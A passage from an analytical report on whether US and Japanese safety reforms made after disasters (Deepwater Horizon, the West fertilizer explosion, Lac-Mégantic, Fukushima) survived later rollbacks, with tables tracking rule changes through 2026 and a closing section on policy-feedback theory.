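The act gave six agencies until April 2011 to jointly write a rule on incentive pay, including bankers' bonuses, but they still have not adopted one. Some of them proposed the rule again in 2024, but the Fed and the SEC did not join, and a joint rule needs all six.

In the list below, "amended" covers changes to a statute or a regulation, and "weakly enforced" means the legal power remains but officials have largely stopped using it. Nearly everything on the list has survived if only repealed statutes count as losses.

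| Provision | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter standards for large banks | Amended | Automatic threshold raised from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018; tailoring in 2019 |
| Stress tests | Amended | Every two years for many regional banks; results averaged under the 2026 changes |
| Capital standards | Amended | Leverage rule eased in 2025; wider cuts awaiting a final vote in December 2026 |
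| Liquidity coverage ratio | Amended | Reduced or removed for many regional banks in 2019 |
| Volcker rule | Amended | Most small banks exempt since 2018; agencies loosened the trading and fund limits in 2019 and 2020 |
| Living wills | Amended | Fewer banks must file, and less often |
| Mortgage ability-to-repay rule | Amended | Easier compliance for small lenders since 2018 |
| Clearing of derivatives | Intact | The separate duty to move some derivatives out of insured banks mostly ended in 2014 |
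| Procedure for closing a failing giant | Intact | Never used |
| Special supervision of risky firms that aren't banks | Weakly enforced | The council chose four companies; by October 2018 none was still covered |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Weakly enforced | Cases dropped, examinations halved and funding limit cut in 2025 |
| Incentive-pay rule | Never finished | Proposed in 2011, 2016 and 2024 |

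## Offshore drilling rules after Deepwater Horizon

The 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico led to two main reforms: a detailed rule on how companies control offshore wells and a breakup of the agency that oversaw those wells. Administrations of both parties have since revised the rule, but most of its requirements have never changed. The breakup lasted almost 15 years, until the Interior secretary reversed much of it by order in July 2026.

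### What failed in April 2010

The rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing an exploratory well about 42 miles off Louisiana, drilled through 13,000 feet of rock beneath 5,000 feet of water. Oil and gas at that depth are under high pressure, and drillers hold them back with a column of heavy fluid called mud. Oil and gas can push into the well if the mud is too light, which drillers call a kick, but mud that is too heavy can crack the rock and leak away. The drilling margin is the safety gap drillers keep between the weight of the mud and the weight that would crack the rock.

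A blowout preventer is a stack of valves and rams on top of the well. Rams are steel blocks that slide together across the opening. A pipe ram seals the space around the drill pipe, a shear ram cuts the pipe, and a blind shear ram cuts the pipe and seals the well. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the Interior Department's offshore safety regulator, described the device as a backstop in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2022). It is meant to keep a kick from becoming a blowout, but it isn't designed to stop a full blowout already under way.

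Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer did not seal the well because the drill pipe had buckled to one side and the blades couldn't cut it cleanly. The explosion killed 11 workers, and an estimated 130 million gallons of oil escaped over 87 days, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

The industry's safety record looked excellent before the accident. Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, notes that companies had drilled 25,000 wells in US federal waters over the previous 25 years without a death from a loss of well control. As in Bennear's work on rare disasters, the long quiet period gave little indication of the size of the risk.

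### The 2016 well control rule

Between 2010 and 2013 the Interior Department issued several narrower rules, including one that required companies to set up safety-management systems. BSEE issued the 342-provision well control rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016), in April 2016, six years after the spill.

Several of the rules addressed what had gone wrong on the Deepwater Horizon. Blowout preventers on the seafloor needed two shear rams, so that one could cut the pipe if the other failed, and a way to keep the pipe within reach of the blades. Companies had until 2021 to install the second ram and until 2023 to meet the positioning requirement.

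Other provisions required crews to pressure-test the blowout preventer every 14 days and keep a default drilling margin of half a pound per gallon of mud. The Interior Department's announcement also listed outside reviews of equipment and real-time monitoring of well data.

In early 2017 Congress could use the Congressional Review Act only against rules it had received since about mid-June 2016. BSEE had finished the rule shortly before then. If it had taken two months longer, Congress could have cancelled all 342 provisions at once.

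### Waivers and the 2019 revision

BSEE began granting waivers soon after the rule took effect. Politico obtained records showing 1,679 waivers in about two years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *DOI Lets Offshore Oil Companies Off the Hook from Safety Testing* (2019). More than a third were for tests of blowout preventers. The Maritime Executive's *Report BSEE Issuing Hundreds of Waivers on Well Safety Rules* adds that hundreds more were for tests of well casing and cement, and that the records end in March 2018.

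The number of waivers doesn't show how much protection was lost, because the regulations allow two kinds. The environmental group Healthy Gulf explained them in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2019). A company can get approval for "alternate compliance" if its own method is at least as safe as the required one. It can also request a "departure", which excuses it from a requirement, just by writing to a local BSEE manager. Judging the waivers would require knowing how many were departures and how many requests BSEE refused. In *Democrats grill offshore drilling safety agency on permit waivers*, the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats complained that the Interior Department had not handed over years of unredacted permits, which might have shown how many waivers were departures.

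Healthy Gulf argued that so many similar waivers amounted to a new rule, which BSEE should have published for comment. The waivers also helped shape the next version of the rule, because BSEE reviewed its lists of past waivers when it chose what to revise. It said the revision would reduce the need to request them. Coffee's theory predicts this order of events, with erosion first and formal rollback afterwards. But repeated waivers of the same requirement can also be a sign that the requirement suits few wells.

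The formal revision began almost exactly a year after BSEE published the rule. On April 28, 2017, President Trump ordered a review, and three days later the Interior secretary gave BSEE 21 days to recommend whether to suspend, revise or rescind the rule, according to *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026), a timeline kept by Harvard Law School's EELP. BSEE proposed changes in May 2018 and adopted them a year later.

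The Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) counts 68 revised provisions, 274 unchanged ones and 33 new ones, so about 80 percent of the 2016 rule's provisions stayed the same. That percentage counts a notice about moving a rig the same as a requirement for a second shear ram. It also overstates how much of the disaster's effect survived, because federal well control requirements go back to 1958 and the 2016 rule included older requirements as well as new ones.

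BSEE kept two requirements that it had proposed to relax or drop. It had proposed to let shear rams work in combination, so that neither ram would have to cut every kind of pipe and wire alone. Commenters objected that the well might then stay open if one ram failed. According to BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2019), the bureau kept the original wording mainly because of those comments. It had also proposed to drop the requirement on positioning the pipe, but kept it and let companies meet it with specially shaped blades.

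In comments published by Earthjustice, environmental groups had opposed four changes in particular: a weaker drilling margin, fewer requirements for blowout preventers, the end of a planned list of approved inspectors, and looser rules on real-time monitoring. BSEE kept the default margin and the main shear-ram requirements, but it dropped the list of inspectors and much of the detail on monitoring.

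Public Citizen accused the administration of "gutting" the rule. *More Tweaks Than Transformation in Rewrite of Well Control Rule*, an article in the petroleum engineers' journal JPT, found mostly small changes and called them evidence that memories of the blowout still encouraged caution. Although the journal is sympathetic to the industry, its description fits the text of the rule better than Public Citizen's.

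### Was the 2019 revision a correction?

The change with the clearest value to companies let them test blowout preventers every 21 days instead of every 14. JPT reports that each test stops drilling for about eight hours and that the longer interval would eliminate about nine tests in a year of drilling. At the highest rig rates, around $500,000 a day, that would save about $1.5 million per rig each year.

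BSEE had some evidence for allowing 21 days between blowout preventer tests instead of 14. Brazil, Denmark, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom already allowed this. Wear and tear was the most common cause of the preventer failures that companies reported in 2017, and testing adds to wear. One commenter compared two rigs with similar equipment and found the preventer no less reliable on the longer schedule. Two rigs are far too few to reveal a difference in rare failures, but BSEE also found that the 2016 decision in favor of 14 days had rested on little data.

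To qualify for the longer interval, a company must monitor the preventer's sensors continuously, track recurring faults and send BSEE the data every quarter. With these conditions, the change looks more like a reasonable trade than a concession to the industry.

Removing a requirement for underwater robots was harder to justify. The 2016 rule required that a remotely operated vehicle be able to both open and close the rams on a seafloor blowout preventer. In 2019 BSEE kept only the requirement to close them, reasoning that closing matters most in an emergency and that new technology might make the opening function unnecessary. In 2022 it wrote that it knew of no such technology, and that crews may need to open a ram to repair a well after sealing it. The change probably had little practical effect, because most seafloor preventers already had both functions.

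BSEE also stopped requiring companies to submit test results when none of its staff had watched the test, expecting to save time by handling fewer documents. By 2022 it had found that it needed the results to check that companies had done the tests, and that asking for them was extra work.

The rule required companies to monitor three systems in real time: the blowout preventer's controls, the handling of drilling fluid, and any instruments down the well. Fred Brink, the lead writer of the revision, told the Journal of Petroleum Technology in 2019 that he did not think most companies were monitoring all three. A count of changed provisions would miss this gap between rule and practice, which may have mattered more than many of the revisions.

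### The 2023 restoration and the 2026 proposal

Environmental groups sued over the revision in June 2019. Insurance Journal described the case as ongoing in August 2023, when the Biden administration changed the rule again.

BSEE restored only part of what it had removed. BSEE's *Interior Department Finalizes Well Control Rule to Strengthen Offshore Safety Standards* (2023) lists seven changes, including the return of the opening function for robots and of the requirement to submit test results. President Biden had ordered a review of the 2019 revision. The review concluded that many of the revision's provisions helped keep drilling safe, and BSEE proposed only a few changes. Biden's officials had no reason to defend the revision, so their conclusion is better evidence that much of it was sound than the Trump administration's own arguments for it. They may also have limited the changes because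 they had other priorities and rewriting more of the rule would have taken longer.

The 2022 proposal to tighten the rule drew far less public attention than the 2018 proposal to loosen it. BSEE received more than 118,000 comments on the 2018 proposal, although over 117,000 were versions of a form letter. Bud's Offshore Energy counted 30 comments on the 2022 proposal. Campaign groups could evidently still mobilize people against a rollback eight years after the spill. This is some evidence that public interest doesn't simply disappear, but form letters are a better measure of how well a group can organize than of how much each sender cares.

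In February 2026, during President Trump's second term, BSEE proposed another revision. It would give companies 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating why a part of a blowout preventer had failed (Federal Register, 2026). Companies would send some failure reports only to an outside data collector, if BSEE had appointed one, and would no longer have to submit the qualifications of their outside inspectors unless BSEE asked. The comment period ended on March 25. BSEE does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

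The table follows six requirements through all four versions.

| Requirement | 2016 rule | 2019 revision | 2023 revision | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shear rams on seafloor preventers | Each must be able to cut alone, from 2021 | No change | No change | No change |
| Pressure tests of the preventer | Every 14 days | Every 21 days with BSEE's approval | No change | No change |
| Robots that operate the rams | Must open and close them | Must close them | Must open and close them | No change |
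| Test results, if BSEE did not attend | Send within 72 hours | Provide on request | Send within 72 hours | No change |
| Investigation of a failed part | Finish within 120 days of the failure | Start within 120 days, finish within another 120 | Start within 90 days, finish within another 120 | Return to the 2019 deadlines |
| Outside inspectors | From a list approved by BSEE | Any qualified firm or engineer | Qualifications sent to BSEE with the permit application | Qualifications shown on request |

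The 2016 rule gave companies 120 days in all to investigate failures, and no later version has restored that deadline. The 2019 revision allowed up to 240 days, the 2023 version allows up to 210, and the 2026 proposal would return to 240. The two administrations therefore disagree over 30 days, and both have accepted most of the 2019 extension.

BSEE had a good reason to abandon the 2016 deadline. A company often can't examine a part on the seafloor until it is safe to raise the blowout preventer, and the specialist firms that do the analysis may be overseas and busy. BSEE's reasons for the later changes are weaker. In 2022 it said its experience showed that most companies could start the analysis within 90 days, and in 2026 it cited its experience again to support 120 days. Neither explanation included figures for how long companies take, so there is little evidence beyond the bureau's word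 that the changes were corrections.

BSEE promised a list of approved inspectors in 2016 but never published one, and companies kept using their usual inspectors. BSEE deleted the requirement in 2019, before it had protected anyone. As with the Dodd-Frank rule on bonuses, the protection was lost because regulators failed to finish the reform, not because they repealed it.

The Trump administration estimated that the 2019 revision would save almost $1 billion, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Weakens Offshore Oil Well-control Rule* (2019), while BSEE estimates that the 2026 proposal would save the whole industry $434,412 over ten years, or about $43,000 a year. At the highest rig rates, the annual savings would pay for about two hours of one rig's time. The BSEE estimate probably leaves out the main benefit to companies. BSEE says the extra 30 days could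 spare them from raising a preventer early, and a single day of lost drilling could cost more than the estimated ten-year savings.

Each change of party in the White House since 2016 has led to a new version of the rule or a proposal for one, as the research on party control and repeal would suggest. But the changes have become smaller, and none of the later versions has removed the requirement for a second shear ram. This looks more like two parties disputing the details of a rule whose core they both accept than like the steady decline Coffee describes. The next change could still be larger. BSEE says it will keep reviewing its regulations, and in August 2026 the Interior Department proposed, for the second time under President Trump, to relax separate safety requirements for drilling in the Arctic (Anchondo 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*).

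### Splitting the regulator and joining it again

Before the spill, one Interior Department agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules. Healthy Gulf's complaint summarizes the objection, raised in several disaster reports, that an agency collecting royalties from the companies it regulates will often be tempted to neglect one job for the other. Strict safety enforcement can delay drilling, which also delays the revenue.

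The Interior secretary ordered the breakup of the Minerals Management Service in May 2010, within weeks of the explosion. By October 2011, three separate bodies had replaced it. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) handled leasing and environmental review, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) handled safety and enforcement, and the Office of Natural Resources Revenue collected the revenue.

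On July 10, 2026, Secretary's Order 3451 combined BOEM and BSEE into the Marine Minerals Administration. To justify the merger, the Department of the Interior said that reviews of the disaster had blamed mainly operational failures by companies, not the structure of the old agency. It said that the safety regulations would remain in force and that keeping the revenue office separate would avoid any conflict over money. It also argued that two bureaus with offices in the same cities were paying for duplicate managers, computer systems and support staff.

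Democrats and environmental groups questioned the merger because it reversed a key reform made after the disaster, according to *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026). Keeping the revenue office separate answers the part of the old objection about royalties but not the part about leasing, because one director will now be responsible both for offering the seabed to oil companies and for stopping unsafe work on it. The order says that the merger should help to advance the administration's "energy dominance" agenda.

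The argument that companies caused the accident may well be true, but it doesn't show that the regulator was well designed, because a regulator exists to catch such mistakes. The same applies to the argument that SVB's managers caused their bank's failure. The order's summary of the reviews also omits the 2011 conclusion of the national commission that investigated the spill, which was that the spill's root causes were systemic and might recur without significant reform of both industry practices and government policies.

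However, the split seems to have protected safety less than its supporters hoped. Both bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary, who was also responsible for developing offshore energy. Scott Angelle, who ran BSEE during the first Trump administration, said in a speech that "homegrown domestic energy is what we are going to be about", according to JPT. He added that no amount of oil was worth producing unsafely, but running a separate safety bureau had plainly not kept him from promoting production. The title of a 2016 report by Congress's auditors, included in the Interior Department's 2019 list of disaster reports, says that a restructuring of BSEE had not addressed "long-standing oversight deficiencies".

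The merger's effect on safety will depend on what happens to inspections. The department says the two bureaus carried out more than 12,000 a year. The order requires the new agency's director to expand and modernize the inspection program and to report on it by July 2027. Fewer or worse inspections would support the critics, while more thorough inspections at the same cost would support the department.

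### Why the two reforms fared differently

Congress wrote very little of the reforms that followed the spill into law. In July 2010 the House passed the CLEAR Act, which would have written the breakup of the Minerals Management Service into law, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress also did not act on the national commission's later request for an independent safety agency within the Interior Department, led by a director with a fixed term. The RESTORE Act, which Congress passed in 2012, sends most of the civil fines from the spill to the Gulf states for restoration but does not regulate drilling. By contrast, after the previous major American spill, from the tanker Exxon Valdez, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

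BSEE bases its rule on the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953, which the agency says Congress last revised substantially in 1978. The act requires the Interior secretary to regulate drilling but leaves most of the technical requirements to the department. Each administration can rewrite those requirements if it follows the rulemaking process and can defend its reasons in court.

The breakup had even less legal protection, since one secretary had made it by order and another could reverse it the same way. Yet it lasted almost 15 years, while the original text of the well control rule lasted only about three. The most likely explanation is that few people had much to gain from reversing the breakup. Merging two government bureaus would not save companies anything comparable to the millions of dollars they could save from fewer tests, which gave them reason to press for changes to the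 rule as soon as a sympathetic administration took office.

The difference in procedure affected how much of each reform was undone. To change the rule, BSEE had to publish its proposal and answer objections, and those objections led it to drop the proposed change to the shear ram requirements. The secretary did not have to ask for comments on the merger, and he completely reversed the separation of leasing and safety.

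## Chemical plants, oil trains and nuclear reactors

Oil companies had until 2021 to fit a second shear ram to their seafloor blowout preventers, and no administration removed that requirement before the deadline. US agencies also adopted costly requirements with distant deadlines after a fertilizer explosion and an oil-train disaster in 2013, but repealed them before companies had to comply. After Fukushima, the US nuclear regulator dropped several requirements from a rule before adopting it.

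### The chemical accident rule

In April 2013 a fire at a fertilizer plant in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety that August. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finished its response on January 13, 2017, a week before he left office, by amending its Risk Management Program. The program dates from 1996 and covers plants that hold more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals.

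The amendments required some plants to study whether they could switch to safer technology and, after an accident, to look for its root causes and hire outside auditors. Plants also had to give the public more information and rehearse emergencies with local responders. The explosion in West prompted the rule, but EPA did not add ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer that exploded there, to the program's list of chemicals.

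The Trump administration first tried to delay the amendments for 20 months. A federal appeals court struck down the delay in August 2018, but the ruling made little difference because plants had until 2021 to meet the main prevention requirements. EPA rescinded most of those requirements in December 2019. Many of the 2017 provisions never took effect, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

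The Biden administration restored and expanded the requirements in March 2024, again setting later deadlines. In February 2026, before the main deadline, EPA proposed to weaken them again. More than 13 years after the explosion, no plant has had to complete a safer-technology study under either version of the rule. Industry, states and environmental groups have sued over each version, but Sidley describes most of the cases as "pending but dormant".

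EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) argues that parts of the 2024 rule duplicate the workplace-safety regulator's standard for chemical processes. The agency also wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the requirements have reduced or would reduce accidents. The complaint about duplication is reasonable, and anyone can check it by comparing the two texts. The demand for data is harder to meet, because a requirement that has never taken effect can't have prevented accidents. The closest evidence would come from states such as New Jersey, which already requires some plants to review safer technology.

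EPA estimates its proposal would save $235 million to $240 million a year. The largest item, about $169 million, is money plants would otherwise spend adopting safer technology, so EPA expected the 2024 rule to change how plants operate. Ending outside audits would save at most $7.5 million a year, and EPA is considering keeping a modified version of them for ten years. The proposal would keep the initial safety study for new processes in the program's strictest tier.

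In August 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane reported in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* that the comment period had closed and that a final rule was expected later in the year. EPA does not appear to have issued one by early December.

### Brakes for oil trains

In July 2013 a runaway oil train derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Oil trains also became much more common in the United States, where railroads carried 1.2 million barrels of crude oil domestically in January 2010 and 11.1 million in January 2017, according to GAO.

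The US Transportation Department's rule, issued in May 2015, set standards for tank cars, restricted speeds and routes, and required new brakes on trains with at least 70 loaded tank cars of flammable liquid. On an ordinary freight train, the signal to brake is a change in air pressure that travels from car to car, so the last cars start braking late. The new brakes, called electronically controlled pneumatic brakes, send an electric signal to every car at once. The deadline for trains running above 30 miles an hour was January 2021 if they carried the most dangerous class of liquid, and May 2023 otherwise.

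Two large railroads had asked to test the brakes years earlier, and in 2008 regulators relaxed inspection requirements for trains that used them. This fits Romano's claim that governments adopt remedies that already exist. The remedy also matched the disaster only loosely, because faster braking mainly helps a moving train with a crew, and the Lac-Mégantic train had been parked. Canadian officials found that a crew member's failure to secure the train was one of nearly 20 causes, according to Claims Journal.

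Seven months after the department issued the rule, Congress ordered tests of the brakes and a new cost-benefit analysis as part of a transport law that President Obama signed in December 2015. The law gave the department two years to decide whether the requirement was justified. The National Academy of Sciences declined to run the tests because they could cost more than $100 million and might miss the deadline, so the department ran them itself and hired the academy to review its test plan.

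The new analysis reversed the earlier result. In 2015 the department estimated that the brakes would cost up to $664 million over 20 years and prevent $470 million to $1.1 billion in accident damage, according to an Associated Press comparison quoted by the rail workers' SMART Union. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2018), the notice that repealed the requirement, put costs at $275 million to $524 million and benefits at $94 million to $279 million. The Regulatory Review's *Putting the Brakes on Crude Oil Train Regulation* (2019) gives higher figures for both, but costs still exceed benefits.

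Part of the change reflected new evidence. Oil-train traffic had fallen, which left fewer accidents for the brakes to prevent. Congress's auditors had also reported in May 2017 that the department's forecasts of derailment rates and oil spilled might have been too high for 2015 and 2016. Under the tests for telling correction from capture, this evidence is a stronger argument for the repeal than the lack of research on the brakes.

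However, Associated Press' *APNewsBreak Trump administration underestimated benefits of oil train brakes* reported that the department's new analysis had mistakenly left out up to $117 million in damage that the brakes could prevent. That is more than all the accident damage the department had counted in its most favorable scenario. The department admitted the error but kept the repeal, saying that costs still exceeded benefits. In its own table, costs exceeded benefits by at least $164 million in every scenario, so adding $117 million in benefits would not have closed the gap.

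Preventing a single large accident could have closed the gap of $164 million to $294 million between the brakes' costs and benefits. US agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million, so preventing 47 deaths would be worth about $470 million before discounting. As in Bennear's work, whether the brakes are worth their cost depends on how likely such a disaster is and whether the brakes would prevent it.

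The department repealed the brake requirement on September 25, 2018, with immediate effect and without the usual notice and comment. PHMSA, the departmental agency that issued the repeal, argued that the public had already commented on the analysis and that the law left it no discretion once the department had found the brakes unjustified. Environmental groups appealed to the department in October 2018. They were still waiting for an answer in February 2023, two years into the Biden administration, when Earthjustice (2023) wrote to the transportation secretary to complain.

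That same month a freight train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Senators of both parties responded with a rail safety bill, but Congress did not pass it. Regulators do not appear to have reinstated the brake requirement since. The 2018 repeal left the 2015 rule's tank-car standards and its limits on speeds and routes in place.

### The American response to Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out power to its reactors' cooling systems. A year later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American plants to prepare for accidents worse than those they were designed to withstand. Plants bought portable pumps, generators and hoses, and installed water-level gauges in their spent fuel pools. The NRC also told them to recalculate their flood and earthquake risks with modern methods.

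In December 2016 the agency's staff sent the five commissioners a draft rule that would have made these orders permanent. It would also have required plants to protect the portable equipment against the recalculated hazards, add its use to their emergency procedures, train workers and hold drills. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to keep the orders and drop the other requirements, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019).

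The majority relied on the NRC's backfit rule, which limits the new requirements the agency can impose on plants it has already licensed. The agency generally must show that a change would substantially increase safety and that its benefits justify its cost. The three commissioners found no basis for concluding that the dropped requirements met that standard. They said the NRC could still order changes at individual plants if the new flood and earthquake estimates showed a need for them.

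The backfit rule exempts requirements needed for adequate protection of the public, and the dissenters thought this exception applied. In a letter to senators published by the NRC (2019), Commissioner Jeff Baran called the vote "a complete U-turn". He wrote that the commission had repeatedly and unanimously found that adequate protection required standards based on the new hazards. His colleague Stephen Burns said the majority would "significantly weaken" the agency's most enduring response to Fukushima, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*.

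Baran's argument about the equipment is persuasive, because a pump bought for floods is little help if floodwater reaches it. According to Claims Journal, the nuclear industry answers that plants store the equipment in concrete bunkers, but a bunker built for the old flood estimate may not withstand a flood of the size now estimated. The case for requiring drills is weaker, because NRC guidance still treats them as part of an acceptable way to comply, as the NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis* explains.

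Coffee's account of lobbying doesn't fit this case well. Baran wrote that nobody who commented on the draft, including the industry, had questioned the need to protect the equipment from the new hazards. Companies may have lobbied in private, but based on the documents, the majority's view of the law is a likelier explanation. The agency's lawyers had recently told staff to apply the backfit rule more strictly.

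The safety rule that the NRC published in August 2019 was narrower than its draft, a loss that a list of repeals would not show. American plants now have more equipment than they did in 2011 and a permanent duty to maintain it, but fewer duties than the draft proposed. How much the narrowing reduced safety depends on what the NRC then required of each plant, which can't be determined from the rule.

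The rule still appeared to be in force in late 2026, but the NRC was rewriting many of the regulations around it. President Trump had ordered an overhaul of the agency in 2025. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to use the likely frequency of accidents to decide which ones plants must be designed for, with a final rule expected in December, according to NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026). *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a second proposal, from September, which would relax earthquake design rules for lower-risk cases. It would also change the procedure that decided the 2019 vote, which governs how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants.

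### Japan's response

Japan had 54 reactors in 2011, which produced nearly 30 percent of its electricity, and by May 2012 all of them had stopped. In 2012 its parliament created an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority and limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20 years. In September 2012 the government announced that it aimed to end nuclear power in the 2030s. Existing reactors could not restart until they met the authority's 2013 standards, which required much stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis.

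Japan dropped that aim quickly. A new government took office in December 2012 and, in its 2014 energy plan, called nuclear power an important source of electricity. In 2023 parliament loosened the age limit by letting operators exclude from a reactor's age the years it was shut down for reasons such as safety reviews, so a reactor can now run more than 60 years after it first started. The 2025 energy plan omitted the earlier pledge to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible.

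Japan's safety standards outlasted its plan to abandon nuclear power. In March 2020 a utility had to shut a reactor at its Sendai plant after missing a deadline to build facilities to protect against terrorist attacks. In November 2024 the nuclear regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault underneath. By the end of 2025 only 14 reactors had restarted.

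Japan's energy policy alone suggests that its response to Fukushima collapsed within two years, but most of the response appears to have lasted in the standards. Japan also started from a different position than the United States. Its reactors were already off, so delay hurt the utilities and gave them a reason to comply. American reactors kept running, and the NRC had to justify each new demand.

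### What is known about enforcement

Data on enforcement are far worse than data on the text of regulations. An agency may not publish data on how carefully its inspectors check a chemical plant, or may publish data that are hard to interpret.

In February 2026, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff proposed to cut the hours that inspectors spend on a typical reactor by 38 percent, from 2,018 a year to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). They also proposed to halve the hours for security inspections. Yearly inspection time for exercises that simulate an attack on a plant would fall from 287 hours to between 149 and 170. The staff said the new program would focus on the inspections that matter most for safety.

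Both parties contributed to these cuts. The drop from 2,018 to 1,245 includes changes already approved under a 2024 law, signed by President Biden, that directed the NRC to be more efficient. In a letter to the NRC's chairman published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the top Democrats on two spending subcommittees wrote that the agency had "rebaselined" its reactor oversight and security programs by September 2026. They counted 27 rulemakings under way and asked which inspections the NRC had postponed or narrowed to make time for that work.

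Inspection hours are an imperfect measure too. A 38 percent cut could have little effect on safety if inspectors drop visits that rarely find anything, but dropping visits that make operators careful could have a large effect that might not be visible for years. Penalties are harder still to interpret, since total fines at chemical plants could halve either because inspectors made half as many visits or because the plants became safer.

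Weak enforcement can also come before a disaster. The workplace-safety regulator had last inspected the plant in West in 1985, 28 years before it exploded. In 2006 the EPA fined the owner $2,300 over its risk management plan. Inspections and fines might not have prevented the explosion, but this record is a reason not to assume that a plant follows the rules that cover it.

Missed deadlines are easier to count, but counting them can make a repealed rule look like one that was followed. No railroad missed the 2021 deadline for electronic brakes, because the Department of Transportation had already removed the requirement.

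### The cases side by side

These cases are well known because people fought over them, so the table below can't show what share of post-disaster rules governments weaken, or how soon they usually do it. The tank-car standards in the 2015 rail rule, for example, get far less attention than the brake requirement, largely because the 2018 repeal left them in place.

The years run from adoption to the first known weakening, which can be a delay or waiver. The last column is a rough judgment because a bank's stress test and a drilling company's shear ram have no common unit of comparison.

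| Reform | Adopted | Years to first weakening | Means | How much remains in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-Steagall's separation of banking | 1933 | About 50 | Federal Reserve decisions, then a statute | Little |
| Sarbanes-Oxley auditor's attestation | 2002 | 4 at most | Agency delays, a softer standard, then statutes | Most, measured by investors' money |
| Dodd-Frank Act | 2010 | 4 | Spending bill, then a statute and agency rules | Most of the statute; weaker standards for regional banks |
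| Split of the offshore regulator | 2010–11 | About 15 | Secretary's order | Part; only the revenue office is still separate |
| Offshore well control rule | 2016 | Under 1 | Waivers, then an amended rule | Most, including the second shear ram |
| Chemical accident rule | 2017 | Under 1 | Delay, then an amended rule | Emergency measures; the main prevention requirements are back but not yet due |
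| Electronic brakes for oil trains | 2015 | 3 | Review ordered by Congress, then repeal | None of the brake requirement; most of the wider rule |
| US post-Fukushima rule | 2019 | Narrowed before adoption | Commission vote | The 2012 orders, but not the four requirements dropped from the draft |
| Japan's aim of ending nuclear power | 2012 | 2 | New government's energy plan | None |
| Japan's 40-year reactor limit | 2012 | 11 | Statute | Part; years offline no longer count toward the maximum |

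## Why some reforms stick

Offshore drillers still have to fit a second shear ram, although regulators have revised the well control rule twice. Regulators repealed the requirement for electronic brakes on oil trains before any railroad had to install them. A possible explanation for this kind of difference comes from research on policy feedback, which is how a policy, once in place, changes the politics that decide its future.

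### How policies change their own politics

The idea goes back to the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics". A tariff, for example, helps certain factories grow, and their owners then lobby to keep it. Feedback became a field of research in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when scholars of the welfare state such as Theda Skocpol and Paul Pierson studied why some social programs were so hard to cut. In a 1993 article, Pierson argued that policies give people resources, such as money or access to officials, and shape how they see the government and their own place in it.

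The best-known kind of feedback comes from beneficiaries who organize. After the US Civil War, as Congress expanded pensions for Union veterans, more of them joined the Grand Army of the Republic, the main veterans' association, which then set up a committee in Washington to lobby on pensions. But the benefit has to be large enough for people to fight over. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), give the example of Model Cities, a 1960s program meant to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. By the time Congress passed it, 227 congressional districts were eligible for the same total amount of money. No city received enough to care much about the program, and it was absorbed into another funding stream a few years later.

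Firms and households also adapt to a policy by buying equipment, training staff and making plans that are worthwhile only if the policy continues. Pierson borrowed the term "increasing returns" from economics for this process, because the advantage of staying with the policy grows as more people adjust to it. A country that drives on the right could switch to the left, but every year of road-building makes the switch more expensive. Firms may make these investments even if they opposed the policy and still lose money because of it. This adaptation is the main route to entrenchment, the process by which a policy becomes harder to undo.

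Agencies can also defend the reforms they administer. US Social Security, the federal pension program, had few recipients during the Second World War, but its officials helped protect it from cuts and later lobbied Congress to expand it. Agencies with little independence are less effective. Patashnik and Zelizer contrast the federal housing department, which failed to tackle residential segregation around 1970, with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which successfully challenged discrimination in hiring. The recent history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests that an agency's ability to defend a reform has limits. The bureau had expert staff and protected funding, but a hostile acting director could still stop most of its work.

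A policy can also create its own opponents. Researchers call this self-undermining feedback. In 1988 Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, and charged the richest recipients up to $800 a year extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed, even among poorer retirees who stood to gain the most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. Opposition can also grow slowly. Farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups all backed the European Union's early support for biofuels, but some turned against it as the effects on food prices and land use became clearer. The EU then reduced its support without ending it.

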